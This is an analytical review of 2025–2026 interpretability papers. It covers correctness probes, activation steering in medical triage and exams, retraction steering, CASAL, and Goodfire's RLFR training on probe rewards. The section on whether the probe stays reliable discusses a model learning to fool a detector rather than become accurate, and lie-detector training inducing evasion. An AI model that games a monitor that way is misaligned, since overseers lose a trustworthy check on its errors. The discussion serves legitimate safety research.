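In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether changing activations could correct errors in medical triage. They asked models whether each of 400 patient cases contained a hazard that required action, and 144 did. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians decided the correct labels, and the researchers classified the models' free-text responses by searching for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider".

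Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards, yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The other model, Steerling-8B, detected 51. Its computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, which an operator can strengthen or weaken.

The researchers tried four ways of changing the activations:

- In Steerling, they overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with the type of hazard.
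- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-encodes hidden states as thousands of features. They then set 20 hazard-related features to their average level in detected hazards, or to twice that level.
- At layer 22 of Qwen, they added a "correction direction", a step they call activation patching.
- At layer 23, they added what they call a truthfulness separator vector.

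The table gives the main settings and their random controls. The rows for Steerling cover only the physician-written cases.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
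| Qwen: correction direction, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: correction direction, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: separator vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: separator vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

In Steerling, switching the hazard concepts off worked better than any other setting for them, but switching off random concepts did slightly better. Basu and colleagues attribute these corrections to general disturbance. The separator vector at full strength did best, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues write that the results suggest "fundamental limitations of inference-time representation-level steering".

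That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The correction direction and the separator vector are computed and applied the same way, one layer apart. Each is the average hidden state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1 and added at the last token. The paper reports no steering along the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, and the separator vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with that direction. The autoencoder result is also hard to interpret. Later layers may have compensated for the edit, as Basu and colleagues suggest, but the results would also be zero if the edit had never reached the model.

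### How large the clinical gap is

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's internal knowledge and its output, which they calculate by subtracting the model's sensitivity (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). The two metrics aren't comparable. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks hazards above other cases, while sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one threshold, and a model can reach 100% by flagging every case. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The model was right on 281 of the 400 cases (70%) and the probe on 96%, a gap of 26 points.

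Even that may be too large, because the keyword search missed many good responses, such as those that said "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729, so Qwen had caught about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this flaw doesn't bias the estimated effects because it affects steered and unsteered responses equally. But steering could change "the patient's provider" to "your provider", and the original search would count that as a corrected error. The researchers also built the steering directions by comparing responses the search accepted with those it rejected, so the directions may partly represent wording.

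The source of the cases could have helped the probe. The physician-written half contains 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that could only distinguish the two sources would reach an AUROC of about 0.83, and the paper reports no control for this. But source alone can't explain the probe's AUROC of 0.982. At that AUROC, the probe wrongly orders about 660 of the 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one harmless case. Even if all of these errors were among the 8,976 pairs in which both cases are physician-written, the AUROC within that half would be about 0.93. The AUROC on the real messages, which include only 12 hazards, could be as low as 0.71.

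Vocabulary may explain more of the probe's performance. The probe reaches 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing. The states at this layer, averaged over the input, probably show little beyond which words a message contains. Words such as "overdose" are good evidence of a hazard, but a model can represent them without inferring that the patient is in danger.

These results could overstate or understate how well steering works. Basu and colleagues don't report how many harmless cases the steered model flagged. At their best setting, the model detected a net 15 more hazards, but 15 new false alarms among the 216 harmless cases it originally got right (7%) would cancel the gain in accuracy. They also built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which probably makes the result look better than it would on new cases. However, the net gain from the separator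 vector was still rising at the strongest setting tested, from 10 at α = 5 to 15 at α = 10, so stronger steering might have corrected more errors.

### Fixed vectors on medical exams

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) chose errors that should be easier to correct, namely wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in at least six of ten samples. Liu calls this pattern overthinking. It accounted for 31% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

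A linear probe could distinguish overthinking from right answers with up to 81.5% accuracy, but it was less accurate at distinguishing overthinking from other kinds of error. The abstract gives a balanced accuracy of 71.6% for the second task. According to the main text, however, 71.6% is the ordinary accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, and the balanced accuracy is 62.3%.

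Liu then tried 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength, mostly on all 1,273 test questions. The vectors included probe weights, differences between averages, and combinations of up to five directions. The table gives representative results, and also includes two methods outside the 29, erasing a direction and using a learned adapter.

| Change to the hidden states | Change in accuracy, points |
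|---|---|
| Vector chosen for the type of failure, one layer | −0.2 |
| The same, three layers | +0.2 |
| The same, five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors taken from the end of the question | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Shared "correct minus incorrect" vector for every question | −12.1 |
| Overthinking direction erased | −3.6 |
| Learned adapter | +2.8 |

The interventions were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined in detail, and one option letter came to account for 33% to 52% of the answers. Pushing the model towards the same tokens on every question would produce this kind of shift. To check the code, Liu also steered refusals on 50 borderline requests, and refusals rose from 4 to 9.

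Liu acknowledges that each comparison had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points, but argues that so many results near zero are decisive together. Here Liu treats the tests as independent, although they share the same questions and use related vectors. A large gain is still unlikely. For the vector chosen by type of failure, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. The results for nine settings on a Qwen model were also within one point of zero.

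To explain the failures, Liu measures how far a direction differs from what several kinds of failure have in common:

specificity = ‖v − v_shared‖² / ‖v‖²,

where v_shared is the part of v that lies along the average of the directions for three kinds of failure. Specificity is 0.119 for overthinking and 0.999 for refusal. Liu suggests that the overthinking direction overlaps with the computation that produces answers, so pushing along it disturbs that computation, while refusal has a direction largely to itself. Erasing the overthinking direction supports this, since it corrected 131 answers and broke 177, whereas erasing random directions made almost no difference on average. But the same result would follow if correct reasoning required the direction, as Liu points out. And with only two directions to compare, specificity is a plausible warning sign rather than a tested predictor of steering.

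Using a probe on the same hidden states to choose among ten samples did raise accuracy by 5.3 points, although a majority vote raised it by 7.4.

### Neurons, code and smaller models

Steering individual neurons has not worked better. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models on four sets of medical questions. Their probes detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. They then changed the neurons most closely associated with errors, as well as two directions derived from all the neurons in a layer. Changing the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. None of the 16 comparisons across models and datasets was significant, though several had fewer than 50 wrong answers.

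The correctness signal in this study may be less readable than the title suggests. The main AUROCs pool four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but less than 5% of those in the easiest dataset. By the paper's counts, a detector that only knew which dataset a question came from would score 0.77 for Meditron, close to the probe's 0.80. On MedQA alone, Meditron's probe scored 0.58. For Llama-3.1-8B, the dataset-only detector would score 0.67, well below the probe's 0.86. A direction that mainly identifies the dataset is unlikely to correct an answer, so the failure to steer Meditron is weak evidence about correctness signals.

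*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing passing and failing programs for the same task. It studied diffusion language models, which start with a partly masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing one token after another, so a correctness signal could in principle arrive while the program can still change. On one of these models, DiffuCoder-7B, the probe reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.842, but the entropy of the model's token probabilities reached 0.838, so the hidden states added almost nothing.

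Steering DiffuCoder's activations along the average difference between passing and failing programs lowered the share of programs that passed their tests, in whichever direction the model was pushed. The share fell from 43.3% without steering to 38.8% when pushing towards "passing" and 29.8% when pushing towards "failing". Random directions of the same strength left it at 42.9%. In a second test on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when pushed towards "passing" and 5 when pushed towards "failing". It solved 15 when the push towards "passing" was limited to positions that were still masked.

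Changing the activations along this direction therefore affects the output, but only makes it worse. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict of "pass" or "fail" is too coarse to guide a repair. Two programs may both be labelled "fail" when one needs < changed to <= and the other needs a different algorithm. The average difference between passing and failing programs doesn't specify either change. Pushing the activations toward failure doesn't require a specific change, because there are many ways to break a working program.

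They also trained a direction on eight examples to raise the probability of reference solutions. With it, the model solved only 5 of the 30 tasks, and the number of programs that compiled fell from 26 to 9. So optimising a fixed vector for the desired text is not enough either, at least with so little training data.

In the most extreme result, from *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering did not correct a single wrong answer. Roy, Misra and colleagues steered seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along the directions of their probes at six strengths, and all 42 combinations of model and strength failed. The researchers changed only one layer at one token position and acknowledge that the settings may have been badly calibrated. A push too weak to change any answers would also produce zero corrections, so this result is weaker evidence than its uniformity suggests.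 In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, steering changed accuracy only slightly and inconsistently.

### Making a model take back an answer

Steering can have a large effect on whether a model retracts a wrong answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies retractions, in which a model gives an answer and then immediately labels it wrong. For example, when asked for a politician born in New York City, a model may name Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that contradicted the model's answers to separate questions about the facts, so the model had the information needed to identify the mistake.

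Yang and Jia computed a vector by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, using three other question-answering datasets. Researchers usually compute a correctness direction this way, but Yang and Jia call theirs "belief" because, on their test questions, it predicted retractions much better than it predicted correctness. They added or subtracted the vector only at the last token of the answer, in nine of Llama-3.1-8B's layers. Subtracting it made the model retract more than 70% of its answers, and adding it brought retractions close to zero. The pattern was the same for three models and two sets of questions.

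This is good evidence that a direction of this kind can control behaviour, not just record how the computation went. The generated text shows part of the mechanism. Without steering, Llama stopped right after its answer 74% of the time on the birthplace questions. When steered towards "wrong", it almost always continued, often with the person's birthplace or profession, which could expose the mistake. Yang and Jia reproduced most of the effect by copying only the attention value vectors (the content that attention passes between tokens) from a steered run into an unsteered one.

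More retractions mean fewer errors only if the model retracts a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. The birthplace test set has 1,202 answers, half of them wrong. The table shows the shares of wrong and right answers that Llama retracted, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% | 3% |
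| Question rephrased as "Can you name...?" | 46% | 5% |
| Rephrased, pushed towards "wrong" | 89% | 79% |
| "is" added after the answer | 57% | 12% |
| "is" added, pushed towards "wrong" | 97% | 96% |
| "is" added, pushed towards "right" | 32% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned to confirm or retract | 85% | 24% |

Steering the activations towards "wrong" after the added "is" lowers the model's threshold for retraction so far that it retracts almost every answer. Its retractions therefore no longer help users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On a second dataset, about celebrities' children, the model retracted 82% of the wrong answers and 88% of the right ones at the same setting.

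Some combinations improve on the unchanged model. With "is" added and the activations pushed towards "right", the model retracts more wrong answers and fewer right ones, although the extra retractions come from the added word, and the push makes the model more cautious about retracting. Rephrasing the question, which requires no access to the hidden states, raises retractions of wrong answers by 20 points and of right answers by only 2.

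A system could steer only the answers that a correctness probe flags. But if steering makes the model retract nearly all of them, the retractions add little to the probe's flags, and the system could attach a warning to those answers instead. Steering would be more useful than a warning only if the model then gave a better answer. Yang and Jia took mathematics problems where Llama had made a mistake partway through, and steered it towards "wrong" at the token where the mistake occurred. The model then reached the right answer in 20% of these cases. This required knowing where the mistake was, and the probes that Subhnil and colleagues trained to find the fatal step did about as well as a fixed rule, or worse.

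### Changes that depend on the question

A method can avoid the limits of a fixed vector by computing a different change for each question. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), Park, Pyun and Jo do this by comparing two parts of the hidden state. The coordinates in a "knowledge subspace" indicate which option is probably right, and those in a "prediction subspace" indicate which option the model is about to choose. The two subspaces move further apart in deeper layers. Across eight benchmarks, models whose subspaces were further apart had a larger gap between the knowledge that could be read from them and the answers they gave.

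Their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state so that the prediction coordinates agree with the knowledge coordinates. If the knowledge coordinates indicate option B and the prediction coordinates indicate A, KAPPA pushes the state from A towards B. If the next question has the opposite pattern, it pushes from B towards A, whereas a fixed vector would push in the same direction both times. KAPPA also changes the part of the state known to predict the model's choice, instead of assuming that the part used to read correctness controls that choice. Park and colleagues report that KAPPA consistently narrowed the gap and improved accuracy over existing methods that intervene during generation.

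However, the knowledge coordinates already identify an option, so a system could return that option directly, as *LUMOS* does with its probe. For a multiple-choice question, changing the model's computation is worthwhile only if it works better than this simpler approach. KAPPA could be more useful if correcting the choice also improved an explanation the model writes afterwards, but it needs a list of options, which open questions don't provide.

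Liu's learned adapter also computes its change from the hidden state:

h′ = h + f(h),

where f is a small neural network that passes the state's 4,096 numbers through a layer of 64. Liu trained it to move the states of overthinking errors towards the average state of correct answers, and to leave correct states mostly unchanged. It corrected 140 answers and broke 104, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). This is the only statistically significant gain in Liu's steering experiments on MedQA. It needs replication, because the accuracy of the unsteered model varied between 64.0% and 68.9% across the paper's comparisons, which is a larger spread than the gain.

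Liu used a correctness probe to score every token on 300 questions and steered with a fixed vector only when the score was low. This avoided most of the 8-point drop in accuracy that constant steering had caused, but produced no significant gain. The probe had been trained on the last tokens of complete answers and scored 93% of earlier tokens below 0.5, so it steered almost constantly at the standard threshold.

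### How far the failures reach

Steering most clearly affects whether a model refuses or complies, and whether it stands by an answer or retracts it. Each is a choice between two behaviours that one direction can represent for every question, so the steering vector doesn't need to contain the answer. Exam questions and programs need a different correction each time, and none of these studies found a fixed vector that reliably supplied it. Detecting clinical hazards is an intermediate case. The verdict is binary, and strong steering did catch more hazards, but without the number of false alarms, we can't rule out that the model just had a lower threshold for flagging them.

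The negative results cover more than single vectors at single layers. Liu also tested changes to three and five layers at once and to subspaces of up to five dimensions, and the other studies included changes to autoencoder features and groups of neurons. Almost all the tests, however, applied a change fixed in advance to models with at most about eight billion parameters. The results give little reason to expect a fixed correctness direction to repair varied errors, but they don't support a general claim that changing activations can't correct a model.

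Methods that use the question to compute the change have had better results so far, but they need more training. KAPPA has to learn which directions carry knowledge and which carry the model's choice, and Liu's adapter has about half a million weights. A developer could also use the labelled answers that these methods require to train the model itself.

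## Training the model on the probe's signal

Steering changes the hidden states but not the weights that process them. If those weights don't use the direction that indicates an error, steering along it achieves little. Training can change the weights so that later layers do use it. In the notation used for steering, training can change g, the gradient of the logit margin, as well as the state h. It can also make the change depend on the question, which a fixed vector can't do.

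*Features as Rewards*, a web page by Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, suggests three reasons why a model might fail to use information it represents. The model may fail to determine whether the task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident guesses. Or the computation that checks a fact may have little influence on the computation that writes the answer. Training could plausibly address all three, but if the model never learned the right fact, training can at most teach it to withdraw the false claim or not to make it.

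### Steering built into the weights

CASAL, the method closest to steering, trains a model to decline questions it can't answer. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first sample ten answers to each question. They label a question "known" if at least seven answers are right and "unknown" if at least seven are wrong, and drop the other questions. They take one layer's hidden state, h, at the last token of each question and compute v, the average h for unknown questions minus the average for known ones. The target state is h + αv for an unknown question and h − αv for a known one, where α sets the size of the shift. They then train only that layer's weights, minimising the squared distance between the actual and target states.

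After training, the layer makes the change without any intervention while the model writes. The table gives test results in percent. Accuracy seems to cover only the questions that the model attempted, since accuracy and refusals add up to more than 100%.

| Test set and model | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, untrained | 50.7 | 7.9 | 95.8 |
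| TriviaQA, supervised fine-tuning | 35.4 | 15.1 | 90.3 |
| TriviaQA, reinforcement learning | 33.1 | 18.1 | 87.3 |
| TriviaQA, CASAL | 32.4 | 11.7 | 90.1 |
| PopQA, untrained | 74.4 | 18.2 | 91.1 |
| PopQA, supervised fine-tuning | 24.0 | 20.9 | 85.7 |
| PopQA, reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 21.1 | 81.0 |
| PopQA, CASAL | 23.4 | 19.1 | 84.3 |

On TriviaQA, CASAL prevents about 18 wrong answers per 100 unknown questions. If accuracy covers only attempted questions, it also loses about 9 right answers per 100 known ones, from 88 to 80. Withholding answers usually loses some right ones, and CASAL does not make the model answer more questions correctly.

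Ordinary fine-tuning with the same labels eventually does nearly as well, so the main benefit of using hidden states is efficiency. CASAL needed 640 examples to match what the other methods achieved with 12,800, and it used about a thirtieth as much computation per token as fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. Its success is consistent with the failures of steering. A single direction can control whether the model declines, and CASAL uses a signal from the question alone, which indicates whether the model knows the subject rather than whether a particular answer is right.

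Yang and colleagues also report that training a model on TriviaQA cut its rate of wrong answers on another dataset, EntityQA, from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of that drop is uncertain because the untrained model's error rate and accuracy on EntityQA are identical to its TriviaQA results to two decimal places, and another table in the paper gives a different accuracy for EntityQA. Yang and colleagues did not test CASAL on long answers or on reasoning models.

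### Rewards for correcting a claim

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire tried to train a model to correct individual claims in long answers. They applied their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters.

For training data, Gemma wrote about 77,000 answers to the long-form factual prompts that Obeso and colleagues had compiled. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out nearly 5 million claims and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, and left 12% undecided. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Gemma maintained 39% of these claims. Only 15% of its corrections succeeded. Its retractions succeeded 69% of the time, but it rarely made them.

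The researchers used these labels to train four probes. One locates claims in the text. Another estimates whether a claim is unsupported, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out claims. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has succeeded. All four are small attention networks instead of linear classifiers, but the researchers kept Gemma's weights fixed while training them.

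Each round of reinforcement learning then has five steps:

1. The model being trained writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes these answers, and the first two probes use its hidden states to flag claims that score at least 0.7.
3. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 interventions. Each one maintains, corrects or retracts the claim.
4. The frozen copy processes the interventions, and the matching reward probe scores each correction or retraction. The frozen copy also serves as a judge of style, and illegible or vague interventions get little or no reward.
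5. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same claim. It makes interventions above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65. Another term keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40. Without that term, a retraction with an estimated 90% chance of success earns 0.585, so a correction earns more only if its estimated chance of success is above 58.5%. The lower reward for retractions encourages the model to correct a claim when it knows the right answer and retract it otherwise. Maintaining a claim earns no reward.

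### Where the 58% comes from

In use, the system monitors the answer as the model writes it. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes an intervention, the system inserts it into the answer, and the model continues from there. Prasad and colleagues report that, on 999 new prompts, this reduced unsupported claims by 58% compared with the untrained model. The table breaks down this reduction in percentage points, using the counts in their appendix.

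| Source of the reduction | Untrained model with monitor | Imitation-trained model with monitor | RLFR with monitor, one sample | RLFR with monitor, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own writing | 0 | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Interventions left in the context | 26 | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| The interventions themselves, net | 5 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 31 | 39 | 57 | 58 |

The untrained model makes about 17.5 unsupported claims per answer. The trained model makes 15.8 without any monitoring, a reduction of 10%. When the system inserts interventions into the answer, the count falls to 9.6, because later claims no longer build on an earlier mistake and the model may become more careful. The model also makes fewer claims in total, 59 per answer instead of 64.

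Of the 9.6 remaining errors per answer, the monitor catches 5.4, and the model resolves 3.1 of those. The monitor also wrongly challenges 0.9 true claims, which the researchers count as new errors. That leaves 7.4 errors per answer.

The untrained model with the same monitor achieves 31%, more than half of the 58%. Training adds about 26 points. Choosing the best of 32 interventions adds only about one point and requires far more generation.

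The imitation-trained model is a test of whether the labels alone would be enough. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on graded interventions from the probes' training data. Judging by the number of training steps, they appear to have used only the successful ones, about 176,500. This model did 8 points better than the untrained model but much worse than RLFR. Reinforcement learning, however, used almost 12 million new interventions, so its advantage may come largely from the amount of feedback, which the probes made practical. The researchers evaluated the imitation-trained model only once, while the other columns average three runs.

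### How the trained model responds to a flag

With the interventions inserted, the monitor has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so about one in seven of its flags is a false alarm and it misses 44% of the errors. The model corrects 22% of the errors the monitor catches, properly retracts 36% and mishandles 42%.

That amounts to about 1.2 errors corrected and 1.9 withdrawn per answer. In one answer, Gemma wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. It then wrote that it wasn't aware of such a case in 2005 and advised the reader to check. Gemini graded this as a successful retraction, but the reader doesn't learn that the Commission blocked the Siemens-Alstom merger in 2019.

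The model learned to retract errors long before it learned to correct them. The appendix reports runs that recorded the interventions without inserting them. Before training, a single intervention resolved 17% of the caught errors. After 60 training steps it resolved 53%, almost entirely through retractions, and only 3% of the caught errors were corrected. After 360 steps the total was about the same, at 52%, but 17% were now corrected. The reduction in the model's own errors also came after step 60.

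Training also made the model defer to the monitor. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, untrained Gemma kept the claim 38% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because the reward rules give nothing for keeping a claim. The system therefore depends heavily on the monitor's precision. With a fix rate (f) of 58% and a break rate (b) of nearly 100%, the break-even rule b/(f + b) means that the interventions directly reduce errors only if more than 63% of the flagged claims are wrong. A precision of 85% is above that threshold. Precision could be lower on unfamiliar subjects, and the test included none, since all four of its subject areas (biography, medicine, law and citations) also appeared in the training data.

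In about 3% of answers, a mistaken intervention disrupts the rest of the text. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail. It then wrote that it had never heard of the case, and kept making statements about it and retracting them.

### Probe scores and the model's own judgement

The reward probes can also score interventions for best-of-N selection. Prasad and colleagues sampled up to 256 interventions per claim from untrained Gemma, took a majority vote on whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and kept the highest-scoring intervention of the winning type. For comparison, they had Gemma rate its own interventions in writing from 1 to 10.

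With 256 samples, selection by the probes resolved 34% of the caught errors, and selection by Gemma's ratings resolved 22%. The researchers describe the gap as nearly 15 percentage points, but the detailed results in their appendix show a gap of just under 13. They conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the interventions, but that Gemma can't express this ranking in text.

The comparison doesn't show that the ranking is missing from the model's output. The probes were trained on about 628,000 graded interventions, while Gemma had no training for the task. A written score from 1 to 10 also leaves out any extra information in the logits.

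Training on the probes' scores worked much better than using them for selection. A single intervention from the trained model resolved 52% of the caught errors, compared with 34% for the best of 256 interventions from the untrained model. But the quality of the reward seems to matter. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's written ratings as the reward, and the model became more prone to hallucination. They did not repeat that experiment with the final method because of its cost.

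The probes' scores are also cheap. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,000, at $35 per thousand searches for 9.8 million interventions. The $3,800 excludes the cost of the labels needed to train the probes. At the same search price, and with one search per request, checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten would cost about $35,000, and grading some 660,000 interventions would cost about $23,000. Including these labels brings the total for the probes to roughly $62,000, so the saving on a single run is closer to fivefold than to the ninetyfold that Goodfire advertises. A developer could also reuse the probes in later training runs.

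### Reasons to discount the result

Gemini provided the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers. If it consistently mislabels some kind of claim, the probes learn the error, the model is rewarded for it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, using their own web searches, but report no error rate. Having people or another company's model grade the answers would show how much of the 58% depends on Gemini's grading.

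Some of the checks for side effects are reassuring. Without inserted interventions, the trained model made as many claims per answer as the original, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by a point or less, but the score on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. Its promotional page, *Large Language Models*, attributes the 58% reduction to training Gemma with probes as rewards, but a customer would need to keep the monitor running to get most of that reduction.

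So far, the result covers one model and one collection of prompts. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), by a separate group, applies a related idea to a system in which several AI agents answer questions using retrieved documents. Its reward comes from a small classifier, or critic, that takes the strength of the model's attention heads as input. This suggests that the approach is spreading, but the paper doesn't replicate RLFR because it uses a different signal and task.

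### Whether the probe stays reliable

The main objection to all such training is that a model may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The developer would then also lose the probe as a way of detecting errors. The title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) names both possible outcomes of training with a detector. The lie detector in that paper responded largely to whether a statement was true, but also to some irrelevant patterns. A model could in principle learn to produce those patterns instead of true statements.

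Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes read a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained can therefore earn a reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its hidden states. After training, they also had the probes choose among 32 interventions using hidden states from either the frozen copy or the trained model, and about 55% of the caught errors were resolved in both cases.

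Using a frozen copy doesn't rule out the model learning to write text that scores well but is wrong. The best evidence against this is that success rates rose when Gemini graded the interventions with web search, although the probes had learned to imitate Gemini's grades. The unchanged 55% is weaker evidence. A single intervention from the trained model already succeeds 52% of the time, so the rate would probably have been only about three points lower if the probe had lost all ability to rank interventions. Before training, choosing among 32 interventions raised the success rate by 14 points, from 17% to 31%. The smaller gain after training could mean that the interventions have become more alike, or that the probe has become worse at telling good ones from bad.

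The probes that monitor the answer provide better evidence, because the training never rewarded the model for avoiding their flags. In the runs without inserted interventions, they caught 62% of the errors before training and 61% after it, even though they now read the trained model's own hidden states. With inserted interventions, they caught 56% after training, down from 62%, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to detect.

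This suggests using some probes for training and keeping others for detection. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) tests this by training a small Gemma model against one set of probes and checking whether independently trained probes can still detect toxic text. RLFR separates the two roles only partially, because all four probes read the same model and learned from Gemini's labels. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that with longer training, evading the probes might become easier for the model than improving.

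Researchers disagree about whether developers should use internal signals in training at all, and some call it "the most forbidden technique". In February 2026, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda responded in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that he was unsure whether using the technique on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thought that not studying the question would be a clear mistake. One commenter on the post objected mainly to selling the technique to leading AI companies, arguing that these companies need interpretability tools as an independent test of whether a model's aims are acceptable. Another commenter pointed out that all training optimises some imperfect measure of the desired behaviour, and saw no fundamental reason to treat internal signals differently.

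Losing the probe as an independent test is less serious for factual accuracy than for a model's aims, because people can check many facts against outside sources. After training on a correctness probe, a developer can grade new answers to see whether accuracy has risen along with the probe's scores and whether the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones.

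## Who can read the internals

Training a model on a probe's scores requires the model's weights, and every other use of a probe requires at least the model's hidden states. Most users of the leading language models can access neither. They send text to a company's servers and get text back, sometimes with a few probabilities, so they can't run a probe on the model.

### Five levels of access

A user can have one of five levels of access to a model. At the first, the user receives one text answer. At the second, the user can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. At the third, the provider also returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its output tokens, usually with those of a few alternatives. At the fourth, the user can read the model's hidden states, and at the fifth, the user has its weights. The table gives the lowest level that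 each corrective use needs.

| Corrective use | Lowest level of access |
|---|---|
| Checking an answer with a search engine, a calculator or another model | One text answer |
| Retrying, majority vote, handing over questions on which samples disagree | Repeated samples |
| Moving a yes-or-no threshold, ranking answers by P(True), withholding answers with high token entropy | Output probabilities |
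| Flagging, withholding, routing or selecting answers with a probe | Hidden states |
| Steering | Hidden states, with the ability to change them |
| Training on a probe's signal, detectors with LoRA adapters | Weights |

Repeated samples can partly replace output probabilities, because a user can estimate a probability by counting answers. One response with log-probabilities gives the exact value, while an estimate from n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. For a small model, Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold that accepted YES only when its probability was above about 95%. Near that threshold, 100 samples give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and reliably telling 97% from 95% takes around 300 samples.

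### What customers of closed models receive

In late 2026, customers of OpenAI's most capable models don't receive log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must omit the log-probability settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that customers can still get log-probabilities from them by turning reasoning off.

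A customer who turns off reasoning to get log-probabilities could lose more accuracy than the log-probabilities help recover. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, letting the small model reason at length raised its accuracy more than correcting its threshold did.

The optional outputs in OpenAI's API reference include log-probabilities and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, but not hidden states. Because customers can't read the encrypted reasoning, they also can't use another substitute for a probe, a text classifier like the one Subhnil and colleagues built. That classifier counted things such as how often a model revised its work, and it predicted wrong solutions almost as well as their probe did.

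Anthropic offers a compatibility layer, intended mainly for testing, that lets customers use its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability settings as "ignored". A program that requests log-probabilities gets an ordinary answer without them, usually with no error message. Each request returns only one answer, so a vote over 30 samples takes 30 requests. The layer also doesn't support prompt caching, which saves the cost of processing the same prompt again. These limits don't necessarily apply to Anthropic's main interface.

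The evidence for Google is weaker. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, rejected a request for log-probabilities as unsupported. According to a reply in another thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini did not yet support them through the interface modelled on OpenAI's. Neither thread shows what Google returns for its late-2026 models.

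### Developers can probe their own closed models

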